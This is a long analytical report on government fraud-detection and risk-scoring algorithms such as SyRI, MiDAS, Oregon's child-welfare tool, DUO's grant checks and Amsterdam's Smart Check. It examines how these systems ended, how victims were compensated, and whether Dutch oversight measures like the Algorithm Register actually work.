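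Later accounts often depart from the SyRI judgment. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* calls SyRI discriminatory, which is its writers' view and not the court's. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) reports that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI and found the government's interests too weak. The judgment contains no such order. It declares that the SyRI provisions do not bind the claimant organisations and the people whose interests they represent, and it describes the government's aim as "sufficiently compelling". Johnson and colleagues write that the algorithm had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but they seem to have confused SyRI with the childcare benefits affair.

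The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal the SyRI ruling, and it had little to lose by accepting it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, five municipalities had asked for an analysis, agencies had carried out only two, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found in 2019 that SyRI had not detected any new fraud. The court counted five projects as carried out, which is still few for a system with its own law. If SyRI had been finding millions of euros in fraud a year, the government would probably have fought harder or quickly drafted a better law.

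The judges upheld the section of the law that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud, and they refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy the data. Their reasoning could help a government design a lawful successor, with published indicators, a narrower set of data and an independent review before each project.

### In the press: Oregon's child-welfare tool

From 2018, hotline workers in Oregon saw a risk score when someone reported a concern about a child. The tool's designers modeled it on Allegheny County's, but used only the child-welfare department's own records and added a "fairness correction", which the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) described as a way to address bias in the historical data.

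In the spring of 2022, the Associated Press reported on research showing that Allegheny's tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that Oregon's department then emailed staff on 19 May to say they would stop using its own AI tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated.

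It is unclear how much the press influenced Oregon's decision to stop using the system, which Johnson and colleagues cite as a victory for the press. The timing fits their account, and one of Oregon's senators had asked the department about racial bias after the AP story. But a spokesman said that officials had been considering a change for a long time, and declined to explain the decision further. The department was also in turmoil, under a crisis oversight board and about to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years.

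Oregon stopped using its tool after an AP investigation of a different one, in Allegheny County. County officials dismissed the research as "hypothetical", pointed out that social workers could override the score, and kept the tool. Press exposure probably works best on an agency that already has other reasons to change course.

Oregon replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making, a set of standard assessments that many American child-welfare agencies use. The department had also paused a tool for deciding when foster children could return to their families, because the data were inadequate. It had not ruled out using such tools again.

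### By lawsuit: Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency came out of the 2008 recession deep in debt to the federal government, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments. It bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for $52 million. From October 2013, the software not only chose whom to investigate but also decided by itself that people had committed fraud and imposed penalties. Government Technology describes these penalties as four times the sum in question and the highest in the country. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). When claimants' lawyers asked for evidence of fraud, neither the agency nor the state could offer any.

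In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own and required a staff member to verify each one. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year earlier. Redden and colleagues include MiDAS among their cancelled systems, but the agency kept using it, which counts as a repair by the definitions used here. In 2023 the state hired Deloitte, which had also designed the approach behind the Dutch benefits model, to build a replacement.

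Michigan also produced unusually good evidence on the value of human involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016) reported that the agency had checked part of the cases and found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. That well-known figure covers only the first batch, although Carr gives it as the system's error rate. The full review, summarised in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, covered 62,784 cases. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator.

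The percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all claims. The investigators seem to have prevented many wrong accusations, unless they simply got the clearer cases, but more than four in ten of the accusations they were involved in were still wrong. They started from cases a computer had flagged and worked for an agency under pressure to recover money, so requiring a human to confirm each finding may not be enough.

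Idaho and Arkansas used algorithms to decide how much home care each disabled person would get, not to detect fraud. The care was paid for by Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Arkansas many people suddenly lost hours of help, and nobody in the state could explain to one of them why. Courts in both states found that the algorithms violated either the constitutional right to a fair procedure or the rules on how agencies may make policy.

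### What each route took

| System | How it ended | Time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Court judgment, no appeal | 22 months from summons to judgment | The state had to pay €3,250 in legal costs |
| Oregon | The agency's own decision | Weeks after the AP story, four years after launch | None reported |
| Michigan | The agency ended computer-only findings | 22 months of use, then more than eight years until the settlement | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
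| Idaho | Court ruling and settlement | Several years | Claimants' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts |
| Arkansas | State court ruling | Three years | $460,000 settlement |

The costs are not strictly comparable. The Dutch figure follows a fixed tariff and is a poor measure of how much work the lawyers did, while the American figures combine the claimants' costs with the states'.

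SyRI's opponents moved fairly quickly because they challenged the law itself and did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused. Finding such a person would have been difficult because nobody knew who was in the register. In Michigan and Arkansas, people had to be harmed first and then prove their losses. Michigan's class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, began in the year the agency ended computer-only findings, so most of the litigation was about money.

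Oregon's route was by far the quickest, but it left nothing that would bind the next director. No court had ruled on the tool, and the department had not explained what was wrong with it. The SyRI judgment at least sets out conditions that a future fraud law must meet.

Johnson and colleagues also describe how Missouri dropped a home-care algorithm before it could harm anyone. The state had announced its plan before using the algorithm. Legal aid organisations and researchers then worked with nurses to fill in the new assessment for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate whose care the state would cut. They could run this test because officials had published enough information about the algorithm, whereas the Dutch state had refused to do that for SyRI.

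### Why most past decisions stand

People already affected by a system do not automatically get anything back when an authority stops it. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. Oregon, for example, did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations.

Whether governments correct past decisions depends partly on how the system worked. When a score only helps an official choose whom to investigate, the decision that follows formally belongs to the official and stays valid after the score is dropped. A family investigated because of Oregon's tool has no separate decision by the tool to appeal, and may not know that it had a score. In Michigan, the computer's finding was itself the decision. Reopening the cases was a large job, but the agency had a list of these decisions and knew which cases to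 reopen. Having a human make the decision is a safeguard, but it can also make harm harder to correct afterwards.

Idaho's settlement restored people's original care budgets, about as complete a correction as the American cases offer. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs shared $460,000, while hundreds of others whose care the state had cut got no compensation. The organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing and could keep supplying it elsewhere.

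Michigan did more. It reversed 43,928 fraud findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That is about $470 per reversed finding, presumably because many people had not yet paid. The class action continued because refunds did not make up for losses such as a house. But a 2019 decision by the state's supreme court reduced the number of people who could take part, as State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges. The $20 million settlement went to about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused. The court gave its final approval in January 2024, and Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)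 promised payment within weeks.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands went much further. In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the victims of the childcare benefits affair, and each recognised victim received at least €30,000. The government had expected several thousand victims. About 70,000 people applied and 44,000 received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The basic payments alone cost at least €1.3 billion. The total is considerably higher, because the state also compensates further damage, helps with debts and pays the people who assess claims.

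Parents did not need to have had a high risk score to receive the €30,000 from the government. Most recipients had come under suspicion in other ways, and a scheme limited to the people the model had selected would have missed them. Johnson and colleagues incorrectly write that the money went to families falsely accused by an algorithm.

Almost six years after the cabinet's decision, the work is unfinished. By the start of 2026, officials had completed nearly all the full assessments and requests for help with debts, according to the government's progress report on 1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). The remaining work is mostly compensation for damage above the standard amount. Parents can either tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which then works out the damage, or enter their own claim on the government website MijnHerstel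 ("My Recovery").

The website can make an offer within a month, while the foundation takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five victims choose the foundation. Perhaps people whom the tax authority once treated as fraudsters would rather talk to somebody than fill in another government form. In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every victim an offer by the end of 2027. If 675 a month is just enough, roughly 10,000 cases remain, and closing them at the current rate would take until mid-2029.

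### Paying the wrong people

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme, and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, the state would have paid these non-victims at least €600 million.

Most of the problem came from one criterion. The government considered the tax authority biased if it had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a letter that gave the parent a chance to respond. Many parents said they had never received such a letter, and the government believed them. According to NL Times's summary of the investigation, officials had warned from the beginning that the tax authority's records showed letters to many of these parents. The state secretaries in charge knew about the records but did not let assessors use them. Earlier in 2026, the government's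 auditors had concluded that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that nobody could say how many parents had received money wrongly without reassessing every file, and that the letter records had been widely assumed to be incomplete. That assumption was reasonable in 2020, because the service had admitted that it had not always recorded the documents parents sent in. The state had also made parents prove their innocence, so it could hardly ask them to prove that a letter never came. But the government could have tested the assumption by checking a sample of the records against files from the period. Instead, it kept relying on the assumption for years after officials had challenged it.

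The figure of 20,000 depends on what counts as a victim. On the evidence *NRC* reported, a parent who received the letter did not meet the letter criterion, but may still have been treated unfairly by having to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. People with severe damage received much more than the standard amount, so the figure does not show that almost half the money went to the wrong people, although some of the newspaper's sources seem to believe it does.

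In one extreme case, a court in the central Netherlands found that a family which had received almost €700,000 in compensation was, with today's knowledge, not a victim (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, 2026). The ministry will not ask wrongly compensated parents to pay the money back (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026), and after the affair it could hardly do otherwise. Real victims waited longer for help because the scheme was dealing with so many other people.

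### An algorithm to find the victims

The recovery operation also used an algorithm. Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes a first test that sorted applicants into "duped", "possibly duped" and "probably not duped". The test applied fixed criteria to facts such as the amount the tax authority had reclaimed, criminal convictions, and whether officials had labelled the parent as acting with intent or gross negligence. The service has used the scheme's algorithms since January 2021 and plans to continue until the end of 2027.

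The method resembles the sorting that had harmed many of the same parents, although here a place in the top group meant a payment instead of an investigation. The service's reason for using it was also the same, since it had more than 70,000 applications and could not review them all by hand within a reasonable time.

The entry acknowledges that some parents received money they were not entitled to, and that others who were entitled waited a long time because the test had put them in a doubtful group. It is less clear about who made the decisions. It states that an employee carries out every case review, but also that only the two doubtful groups get a manual assessment. If nobody looked at the files of the "duped" group before paying, the decision to give them €30,000 was automated.

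The algorithm probably did not cause most of the wrong payments that *NRC* reported. The entry does not list the letter records among the algorithm's inputs, and state secretaries had also kept them from human assessors. The sorting may have made the problem worse by moving some applications through without a closer look, but neither the entry nor the press reports give figures for this.

The authorities have also found it easier to hand out money than to review the most serious decisions. They had promised to reassess the files of all children social workers removed from affected families. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that this would not happen for the time being. One couple had recently got both their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family. Other parents and children were asking the state secretary to keep the promise.

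## Which checks on algorithms did the Netherlands create, and do they work?

Compensation could only address past harm to families. To prevent more, the Dutch government set up a public register of algorithms and a supervisory unit inside the data protection authority. It also urged agencies to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it. National auditors started testing algorithms, and the courts and parliament softened the benefit rules. All of these checks were still in place at the end of 2026, but most rely on agencies to cooperate.

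### A register without a legal duty

The government launched the Algorithm Register in 2022, partly in response to a motion the MP Jesse Klaver proposed after the childcare benefits inquiry. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). On 5 June 2026, the register's *Dashboard* (Algorithm Register, 2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations.

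Authorities added 272 entries to the algorithm register between July and December 2025 but only 135 in the next five months. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, which may explain the rush. These figures do not show how complete the register is, because the government has no full list of its algorithms to compare it with.

At least a third of the 342 municipalities had published nothing in the algorithm register by June 2026. Gouda and Roermond had not joined, and Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing. Amsterdam had 69 entries. Small municipalities may have little to register, but a city like Maastricht very likely uses some algorithms.

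No general law requires authorities to list their algorithms in a public register. In January 2025 MPs asked the government to consider such a duty, and in September the state secretary answered that it was "not (yet)" opportune. He preferred to turn the government's *Algoritmekader* (Algorithm Framework) guidance into a standard that independent auditors could check, with administrators answering to their elected councils for the results. Two months before his answer, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had asked for a legal duty for government organisations in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025). It repeated the request in February 2026. OpenGlobalRights had counted a mandatory register among the campaigners' important wins because the government had announced one.

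Central government has given its bodies until the end of 2026 to register their automated risk selection tools, the kind of algorithm at the centre of the affair, and mention them in their privacy statements, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). However, an agency may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. The state used the same argument to keep SyRI's risk indicators secret, and the court in The Hague held that secrecy against it. If agencies use the exception often, readers of the register will learn that an agency scores people but not on what grounds.

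### One entry, field by field

The benefits service has registered several algorithms that it uses to compensate victims of the affair. The Algorithm Register entry *Overview of the status of those affected* describes one that has run since December 2021. The service last edited the entry in July 2026 and classes the algorithm as "impactful", the register's middle category, between high-risk AI and other algorithms.

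The algorithm keeps track of the people who applied for compensation. It looks for duplicate applications, determines which letter each person should get, and helps decide which team should handle a case. It also alerts staff when missing information arrives or when a parent has no personal case worker. Officials sometimes check the results by hand, for instance when a victim belongs to a special category.

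The service explains all this in plain language and lists the data it uses, such as payment dates and whether someone lives abroad. It also acknowledges that the algorithm depends on good data and works poorly in unusual situations, which makes its entry more candid than most.

The "Risk management" section of the Algorithm Register entry is blank. The service lists a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which examines privacy risks, but no human rights assessment. The entry has no link to the DPIA, no figure for how often the algorithm gets a parent's status wrong, and no explanation of how the algorithm helps to choose a team. The service's other entry in the register shows that it carried out both assessments for the test that sorted applicants into "duped" and "probably not duped".

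The paragraph on equality is also thin. The service writes that using as little personal data as possible reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But a system can disadvantage people of a certain origin without using any data about origin, as DUO's did.

A parent whose case has stalled can learn from the entry that an algorithm was supposed to detect the delay, and that she can contact the service. To find out what it recorded about her, she would have to separately request her own data.

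### What auditors found in the register

The Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal auditor, checked 37 entries from ten national organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that agencies had almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the publication standard. Under "considerations", agencies wrote almost exclusively about advantages. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and a third of all entries were too unclear for an outsider to follow.

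An empty assessment field in the Algorithm Register does not prove that an agency skipped the assessment, because the agency may have done it without listing it. For example, two entries describe the same short test, which probation staff use to recognise a possible mild intellectual disability. One lists a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and in the other the field is blank.

Software from suppliers is a bigger gap. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. This particularly affects municipalities, which buy much of their software. A city that dropped its own risk model and bought a similar one could easily leave the new one out of the register without intending to hide it.

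The auditors also examined how eight organisations, including the tax authority and the Child Protection Council, used the Algorithm Framework. Six had hardly known about it beforehand. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Staff found the framework too complicated. It also focuses on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as automated risk selection.

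The state secretary had argued that an auditable framework made a legal duty to register algorithms unnecessary. A year later, the government's own auditors found that the framework was mostly not being applied in practice. They suggested a decision tree to show organisations which requirements apply to their algorithms. This would make the framework easier to use, but organisations could still ignore it.

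### An assessment that nobody has to approve

The GDPR requires a DPIA when using personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. The human rights assessment, known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, is broader. Officials have to consider whether the purpose justifies using an algorithm at all and which groups it could disadvantage.

Parliament wanted human rights assessments of algorithms to be routine. A motion by the MP Dekker-Abdulaziz asked central government to register new high-risk algorithms, test them against human rights and report each year on every ministry's progress. In 2022 the ministries agreed to assess the human rights effects of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or a similar assessment. The agreement covers only central government and is not a law.

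The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy told parliament that an evaluation commissioned by the interior ministry in 2025 found great variation in the depth of the assessments. This is unsurprising, since agencies assess their own plans, no outside body has to approve the result, and officials who already have a budget and a launch date have little reason to find a serious problem.

Parliament's request for a scientific standard for models and algorithms had a similar result. The MPs Six Dijkstra and Omtzigt asked how the government would make the standard enforceable. Leiden University studied the question and concluded that a practical aid for reflection and discussion suited the variety of government models better than a uniform standard or checklist. The government now considers Parliament's motion dealt with. One checklist may not suit both a traffic forecast and a fraud model,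 but a separate standard for models that select people would have been possible.

From December 2027, European law will require certain organisations to carry out a test before they use high-risk AI. The data protection authority has told them to start preparing, Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt*.

### A supervisor still waiting for powers

Since 2023 the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, a unit of the data protection authority, has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI that threaten fundamental rights, largely by monitoring and reporting. About twice a year it publishes a risk report that rates the country on nine points, two of which directly concern the checks discussed here. The ratings come from the February 2025 edition of *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* and from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

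| | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | On track | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Needs increased attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |

The authority has an interest in this judgment, because better ratings for supervision would require more powers and money for supervisors like itself. But it gives specific reasons, blaming delays in appointing and funding supervisors and in producing the standards that organisations need in order to comply. It also rates the country's grasp of incidents as insufficient, because incidents often remain hidden and authorities learn too little from them.

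Benefit claimants are only a small part of what the unit has to watch. The main theme of the February 2026 edition is recruitment, and it also covers deepfakes, children's use of AI companions and chatbots that gave voting advice.

The government was also slow to respond. In April 2025 a parliamentary committee asked for the cabinet's reaction to the February report, and the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) sent it in late August.

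The authority's strongest power, which predates the unit, is to fine organisations under privacy law, as it did the tax authority over the affair. It has also kept the tax authority under intensified supervision, and in March 2026 it sent the finance ministry a new assessment, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). A fine paid by one part of the state to another is a weak financial deterrent, but it establishes that a practice was illegal, a finding that parents and MPs could use.

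In September 2026 the authority told the finance ministry that the tax authority may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data to check for discrimination, as Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*. This removed an obstacle to better testing, because an agency that may not know anybody's ethnic origin cannot easily find out whether its model treats people of different origins differently. The permission is also a risk, given what the tax authority did with data on nationality, so it matters who can see the data and whether staff keep it from those who select cases. The permission does not oblige anyone to carry out the check.

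### What the Court of Audit found

The Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit) is independent of the government and chooses its own subjects. In 2021 it drew up a framework for judging algorithms, which it then applied to nine of them. Its report *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested") found that three met the conditions and six did not fully meet them. Nine algorithms are too few to support an estimate for the government as a whole. When MPs asked in 2023 what percentage of algorithms fell short, the Court replied that it could not say, because nobody had a central overview of the algorithms in use (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023).

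In October 2024 the Court published a first overview of AI in central government, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, arguing that parliament can only steer the responsible use of AI if it knows where the government uses it. Two weeks later the MP Ergin asked the state secretary about the finding that more than half of the systems had not had a thorough risk analysis (Ergin and Szabó, 2025). The digital affairs committee of the upper house also sent questions (Eerste Kamer, 2025). According to senators from GroenLinks-PvdA, the Court had found that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register. In questions on the Eerste Kamer website, they also doubted whether citizens could find the register at all.

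These numbers cover only AI. DUO's points system and the benefits service's "high benefit, high risk" rule might not have counted as AI. An overview of AI can therefore miss the simple systems that Dutch agencies have used to select students and parents for checks.

The Court can examine a system in detail and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order an agency to stop using it. In May 2025 it criticised an algorithm that the benefits service, the agency at the centre of the affair, uses to find parents who may have to repay large sums, so that it can offer them help. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the register created in response to the affair.

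### Do registers give visibility without power?

A register entry gives readers information but no right to act on it. The OpenGlobalRights essay welcomes the register and the assessments, but argues that attention to individual systems is not enough while politicians still regard poor people and immigrants as suspects. A government with that attitude could publish a complete and accurate description of an unfair system and keep using it.

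The information also does not reach the people it concerns. In a survey for the data protection authority, nearly two in five people did not know they have a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). People unaware of that right are unlikely to search a database of 1,450 entries, and if they did, they could not find out whether a particular system had selected them.

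The MPs Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had played a part in a decision about them, and to explain in the letter how to object. In November 2025 the government answered that a selection tool only helps staff choose which files to examine, and that whether a check follows also depends on things like capacity (Tweede Kamer, 2025). In July 2026 it postponed individual notices until it had the results of a study on algorithms and administrative law. For now, the only notice people get is a sentence in a privacy statement.

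Dutch administrative law defines a decision as a written decision by an authority that contains a legal act, and an automated decision can meet this definition, according to *Netherlands* (2026), a country report in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. People can object to a decision, but a risk score alone normally isn't one, so they have to wait until the agency cuts their benefit. Individual notice matters because even then they may not know that a computer selected them.

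Agencies have reasons to be wary of such a duty. In NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), a network of public service agencies calls automated risk selection essential but accepts that it must be used with care. A notice in every letter could also alarm people whom an official has checked and cleared. But the motion concerned only cases that had led to a decision, and a parent whose benefit has just been stopped has good reason to want to know whether automated risk selection was involved.

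The best reply to the critics is that journalists, auditors and members of parliament can use the register on behalf of claimants, who are not its main readers. There is some evidence that they do. The register allowed the internal auditors to compare 37 descriptions with a common standard. Senators used the 5% figure to press the government, and several motions have demanded deadlines. When *de Volkskrant* reported on the benefits service's algorithm, the newspaper also reported that it was missing from the register.

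Most of this evidence concerns gaps in the register. The register has given outsiders a way to embarrass agencies that do not publish, but there are few signs yet that anyone has discovered a harmful system by reading an entry. That is partly because agencies have the most reason to leave out the systems that would cause them trouble, and they tend to leave blank the fields that would reveal a problem. Embarrassment also has limited effect, as the benefits service shows.

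A legal duty to register algorithms would help with missing systems, but probably less with uninformative descriptions. Agencies already fill in names and contact details conscientiously, and under a duty many would fill in the remaining fields with a few reassuring sentences. Somebody would have to read the entries, reject the bad ones and penalise agencies that did not improve them. The data protection authority is the obvious candidate, but it would need staff to do this.

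### The rules that made the debts

The most important change for parents came from the courts, whose judgments of October 2019 allowed proportionate recovery. In 2020 parliament added the hardship clause that the 2005 law had lacked. Both changes protect parents from the consequences of a check, whether a model, a tip-off or chance led to it.

The state also paid for lawyers for parents who applied for compensation, which helped people the government already recognised as possible victims. Someone who receives a new repayment demand has to rely on ordinary legal aid, and first has to realise that the demand might be wrong.

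Parliament and the courts did not change the basic design. The service still pays in advance based on estimates, so people can still end up with debts through no fault of their own. For example, a late payment of several months' wages or benefits can raise a person's income for that year and lower their other benefits. The tax authority, the employee insurance agency and the social affairs ministry are working to improve information and reduce such side effects, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat.

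On 4 December 2026 the government sent parliament an evaluation of the benefits law and the service's work from 2021 to 2025, together with its response, *Beleidsreactie periodieke rapportage Toeslagen* (2026). An earlier evaluation covered 2016 to 2020, when the strict rules were still causing large debts.

### The checks against the four tests

| Check | Binding | Staffed | Covers new systems | Enforced |
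|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No general legal duty | A small central team, but agencies write their own entries | In principle, with gaps for bought software | No penalty for a missing or blank entry |
| Human rights assessment | Agreement between ministries, no general law | The agency assesses itself | Mainly new high-risk AI | Nobody has to approve it |
| Data protection authority | Privacy law is binding, but powers over AI were delayed | Yes, for a very broad task | Yes | Fines and intensified supervision |
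| Court of Audit | Its recommendations are not | Yes, and independent | A selection | Publicity only |
| Proportionate recovery and hardship clause | Yes | Officials and judges | Yes, however the agency chose the case | If the parent objects or an official acts |

None of the checks aimed at algorithms passes all four tests. The authority comes closest, because privacy law applies to spreadsheets as well as trained models. But its investigation of the benefits service took three years, and the service kept checking claims during that time.

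### Which reforms would have helped the families?

Proportionate recovery of benefits would have helped most. The hypothetical mother who missed one payment would have owed a small sum instead of a whole year's benefit, no matter how officials had selected her. A check on algorithms could not have protected the many victims the model never selected.

The hardship clause would have been less reliable. Officials could no longer have claimed that the law left them no choice, but they would still have had to choose to apply the clause while under pressure to recover money. It would probably have helped more in court, where a judge could have applied it without regard to the service's targets.

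Legal help would have made a difference even under the strict rule. Few parents filed an objection, although in the service's own sample most parents who challenged a decision succeeded. A lawyer who asked for the file could have spotted a missing reminder in a few minutes.

The register and the assessment would mainly have helped with the discrimination. A complete register entry in 2013 would have listed Dutch citizenship among the indicators, and parliament would not have waited until 2021 for a description of the model. Whether anybody would have acted is uncertain, since the deputy ombudsman knew about the indicator that year and accepted the service's explanation. With more readers, it would have been more likely that somebody rejected that explanation.

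The service might also have written an entry like many of those the auditors read in 2026, with a paragraph on efficiency, a sentence saying that an employee reviews every case, and no impact assessment. The entry could have been entirely true, since officials did review each claim the model selected.

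## Did Dutch authorities stop profiling people who receive benefits?

Dutch authorities stopped using the systems that had become scandals. The government dropped SyRI after the 2020 judgment, the benefits service shut down its risk model the same year, Rotterdam put its model on hold in 2021, and DUO abandoned its points system in 2023. Amsterdam, which had hoped to show that a fair model was possible, shelved its own a few months later.

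Dutch authorities kept using data to choose whom to check. *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling", 2026), by the state commission on discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), describes profiling as a practice that is still spreading and that nobody has a clear view of. The commission defines profiling as any selection of people by shared characteristics taken from data, whether by a trained model, a points system or a simple rule.

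### Rotterdam: what the test found

Some of the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model were facts that a welfare office has good reason to record. Caseworkers, for example, need to know how well someone speaks Dutch before they can offer a course or a suitable job. The model also used language ability to help decide whom the city investigated, and because language ability is closely related to migration background, it could act as a proxy for ethnicity.

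Other inputs came from caseworkers' opinions. According to Braun and colleagues, the model could not process the text of written comments and registered only whether a comment existed. A note that a client showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a note that the client showed no such desire.

The journalists used the model file to run the kind of test the city had skipped. They changed one characteristic at a time and compared the scores. They concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. The test could show that the model treated similar people differently, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because the city knew the outcome only for people it had investigated.

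The city's audit office had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, but outsiders did not learn how it treated different groups until 2023, when the journalists published their test.

### Student grants: an apology and a refund

DUO's points for education, age and distance from the parents' address looked harmless by comparison, and each had some logic. It is fair to wonder why a student would rent a room two streets from home, but the family's flat may have been too small, or the student may have fallen out with a parent.

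Students with high scores were more likely to get a home visit. If inspectors concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, DUO reclaimed the extra grant and added a fine.

The press exposed the system in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about their clients and found that nearly all the students accused of this fraud had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample, but an audit by Holstege and colleagues later confirmed the pattern. *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (Advalvas, 2026) still uses DUO as the standard example of how not to look for fraud.

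In 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, which means using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. An authority can justify such a criterion if it has a legitimate aim and the method is suitable and necessary. Catching grant fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO's justification was weak on necessity because it had not properly looked into alternatives to the algorithm, as the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme notes.

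In November 2024 the education minister announced that the state would return the fines and reclaimed grants of more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million, or an average of up to €6,000 each. Students who had actually cheated also got refunds, because the government considered the evidence against them unlawfully obtained. Unlike most authorities in the cases here, the Dutch government accepted that a flawed method of selecting people for checks had invalidated the decisions that followed. DUO had a list of the students affected, so none of them had to prove anything, which avoided the problem that had slowed compensation in the childcare benefits affair.

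### Amsterdam sets out to build a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, assessed people applying for welfare, while Rotterdam's scored people who already received it. Caseworkers had been screening new applications and passing doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit them at home. Smart Check would take over the first screening. The city wanted it to lead to fewer investigations than the caseworkers' screening did, with a larger share ending in rejection and no bias against vulnerable groups.

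The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In January 2023, while the city was still developing the model, the journalists asked for documents, code and data, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but they saw no sign that anybody had adjusted the numbers.

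None of the model's 15 risk indicators directly recorded gender or ethnic background. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each indicator so that staff can see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city trained the model on past investigations, as Rotterdam had. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label in different ways. The model was therefore learning to reproduce caseworkers' judgments about an unusually suspicious group of people.

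### Four ways of counting unfairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model that let readers calculate what would happen to 1,000 applicants with Dutch citizenship and 1,000 without it.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Dutch citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, according to officials | 470 | 597 |
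| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
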